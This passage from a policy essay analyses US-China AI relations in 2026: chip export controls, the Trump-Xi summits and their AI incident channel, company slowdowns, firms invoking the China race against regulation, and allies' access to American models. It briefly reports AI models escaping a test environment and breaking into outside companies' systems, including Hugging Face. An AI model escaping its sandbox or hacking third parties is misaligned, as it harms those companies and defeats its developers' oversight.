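The controls may have sped up Chinese chipmaking while still reducing China's computing power. Suppose that without them China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10, and that with them it imports 20 and makes 30. Domestic production is three times as high with the controls, but China gets 50 units a year instead of 110. The controls would stop reducing the total only if they raised domestic production by 80 units, enough to replace the lost imports. The Horinger estimate suggests that China has not reached that point, but nobody has measured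 how much computing power it would have had without the controls.

So far, China's conduct gives little support to the fear that chip controls provoke an all-out race for superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. The government also hasn't centralised the country's computing power, a step a state-led AGI project would require.

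China has responded in other ways. In April 2025, Xi told senior officials to "face up to the gap" in core technologies, which Chhabra took as a sign that the state was mobilising to catch up. Chinese developers have made their models more efficient and concentrated on practical uses of AI. White House officials accuse them of distillation, which means training their models to imitate American ones. Distillation would save any developer money, but a shortage of chips makes it more attractive.

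These responses could shorten the American lead, but they don't show that Chinese developers have become less careful. Records of how long those developers tested their systems before and after October 2022 would be better evidence.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the May summit, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails and the H200 chip had been on the agenda. The Next Web called this a "procedural signal" more than a policy announcement. The summit also led to a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the board would leave out the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced chips.

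Before the September summit, Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks on AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said the two countries should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that Washington should show that any rules would also bind American companies. The American side wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It had also suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

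At the September summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted new curbs.

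The channel won't slow AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. If the models had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken this for an American attack. A call from Washington could have corrected the mistake, but only after OpenAI had worked out what happened and told the government.

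Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be a more direct step towards safer AI than an incident channel. But the Chinese state news agency's report on the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention it. According to the report, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

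The Chinese account also leaves out the understanding on military AI, which is known mainly from Bessent's description. According to AsiaOne, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding may mostly extend an existing promise.

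Competition continued during the same week. The rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi. Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments must manage carefully. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. It is unclear whether he rejected strict rules in general or only international ones, but in both reports he said he would not allow anything that stifled AI.

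The Shenzhen meeting went ahead four days after the San Francisco Declaration and three days after the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. This counts against the claim that agreements among allies make agreements with China impossible. Allied agreements might still weaken any agreement with China, which might have offered more if Washington had not just tightened its controls. Neither government is known to have given up an AI system it had planned to build, so there is little sign yet that the talks have slowed the AI race.

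Relations with China may also affect how strictly Washington enforces its controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. DigiChina describes the looser rules on the H200 as part of a wider easing of tensions in which China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November 2026. Washington seems to treat its controls partly as a bargaining tool, since it would have little reason to relax them when trade relations improved if their main purpose were to gain time for safety.

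Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff issues, not AI, as the unfinished business for that meeting.

### Companies that slowed down

AI developers held back several times in 2026 without an international agreement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, a model that could find thousands of flaws in software believed to be secure. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside companies. The Center for American Progress reports that both paused training on new models but largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

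The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies initially signed it. It called for an international effort and singled out the risk from automated AI research, in which AI systems help design their successors. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

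The signatories also said that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pauses that summer show that a company can sometimes slow down alone, but not that it could sustain a long pause. A developer that stops for a few weeks to fix a security problem may fall only slightly behind, while one that stops for a year could lose its customers and staff. An agreement would therefore be most useful for a long slowdown.

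On September 8, Bessent rejected the idea of a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced slowdowns that month. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. Without records of the companies' training and testing before and after September, it is hard to judge how much they slowed.

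Bessent could still be right about China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Beijing has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce the American advantage. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to want a slower pace, because an uncontrolled AI could cause chaos that threatened the Party's rule. It thinks Beijing probably fears a rushed American system more than a Chinese one. Both accounts of China's intentions are inferences from its interests. A specific offer to slow down together, with a way to check compliance, would better test what China would do.

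The US government delayed American models without waiting for China to do the same. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities. The Center for American Progress describes the government's unpublished framework for reviewing such models as effectively a licensing system. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

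The US government was therefore willing to hold back American companies even though some Chinese competitors were not restricted, at least when it saw an immediate security threat. This is evidence against the claim that competition with China makes any delay impossible. It is weaker evidence that Washington would slow a release to prevent a loss of control, because a government that acts to keep a hacking tool from foreigners may not act to give researchers more time to understand a model.

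### How companies use the race with China

American technology companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. An article in Transformer, an AI news publication, traces the argument from that testimony onward, based on a forthcoming research paper.

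In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

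OpenAI cited competition with China when asking for government support as well as lighter regulation. Its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every policy proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres and fewer copyright limits on training data. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

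Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the AI race with China to support different policies that would help their own businesses, though each may believe its argument. Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology widely, which would increase Nvidia's sales.

Transformer also has a possible conflict of interest. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and, under an earlier name, funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China. The article criticises both that approach and the companies that oppose regulation, so the funding doesn't seem to have protected the funder's allies.

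The research shows that companies warn about China, but not how often those warnings change policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of focusing on risky uses. Warnings about China didn't stop Illinois from passing a law that will require independent audits of the most advanced developers from January 2028. To measure the warnings' effect, researchers would need to compare similar bills or ask legislators why they changed their votes.

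OpenAI's conduct shows how a company can support safety while resisting regulation. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". A year earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority. A company could consistently prefer one international limit to many state laws, but if it helps defeat the state laws and no international limit follows, it faces no new limits.

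Talk of a race can also weaken support for safety in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but American competition could plausibly make Chinese development less careful in this way, even if Beijing never orders developers to hurry.

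### Allies and access to American models

Allied governments have had some influence on safety through their testing institutes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that tests by the American and British institutes had led it to redesign some safeguards. These tests improved the companies' products, but neither institute had the power to stop a release. The long interruptions in 2026 came from the US government acting alone.

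In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order did not exempt citizens of allied countries.

Partner countries also had no clear rules to plan around. The Biden administration's AI export rule, since withdrawn, included published controls on certain model weights, but the framework for reviewing new models is secret. An ally that wants to run its hospitals or power grid on an American model can't read the conditions under which it might lose access.

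Rhodium Group's account of a backlash suggests that the June order strengthened the case for national AI models, but the idea predates the order. The European Union announced plans for large AI computing centres in February 2025, and South Korea chose five teams to build national models that August. Losing access may have added support for existing plans, as with Britain's bomb after the McMahon Act. New budgets or contracts that governments explicitly linked to the order would be better evidence that it caused them to build their own AI.

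Many countries can't afford to build a model that matches the best American ones, and Chinese open-weight models give them a cheaper alternative. Anyone who downloads one can keep running it even if Beijing or Washington objects. China has made openness central to its appeal abroad. Xi promoted it when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, though he also said that AI must remain secure and under human control.

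Cutting off allies may therefore push them toward open-weight models, which no government can recall. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model that its developer runs, the developer can restrict it for every user. Once people have copied the weights, neither the developer nor its government can do that. The cutoff could thus make misuse harder to control, even if it keeps the most capable American models out of Chinese hands.
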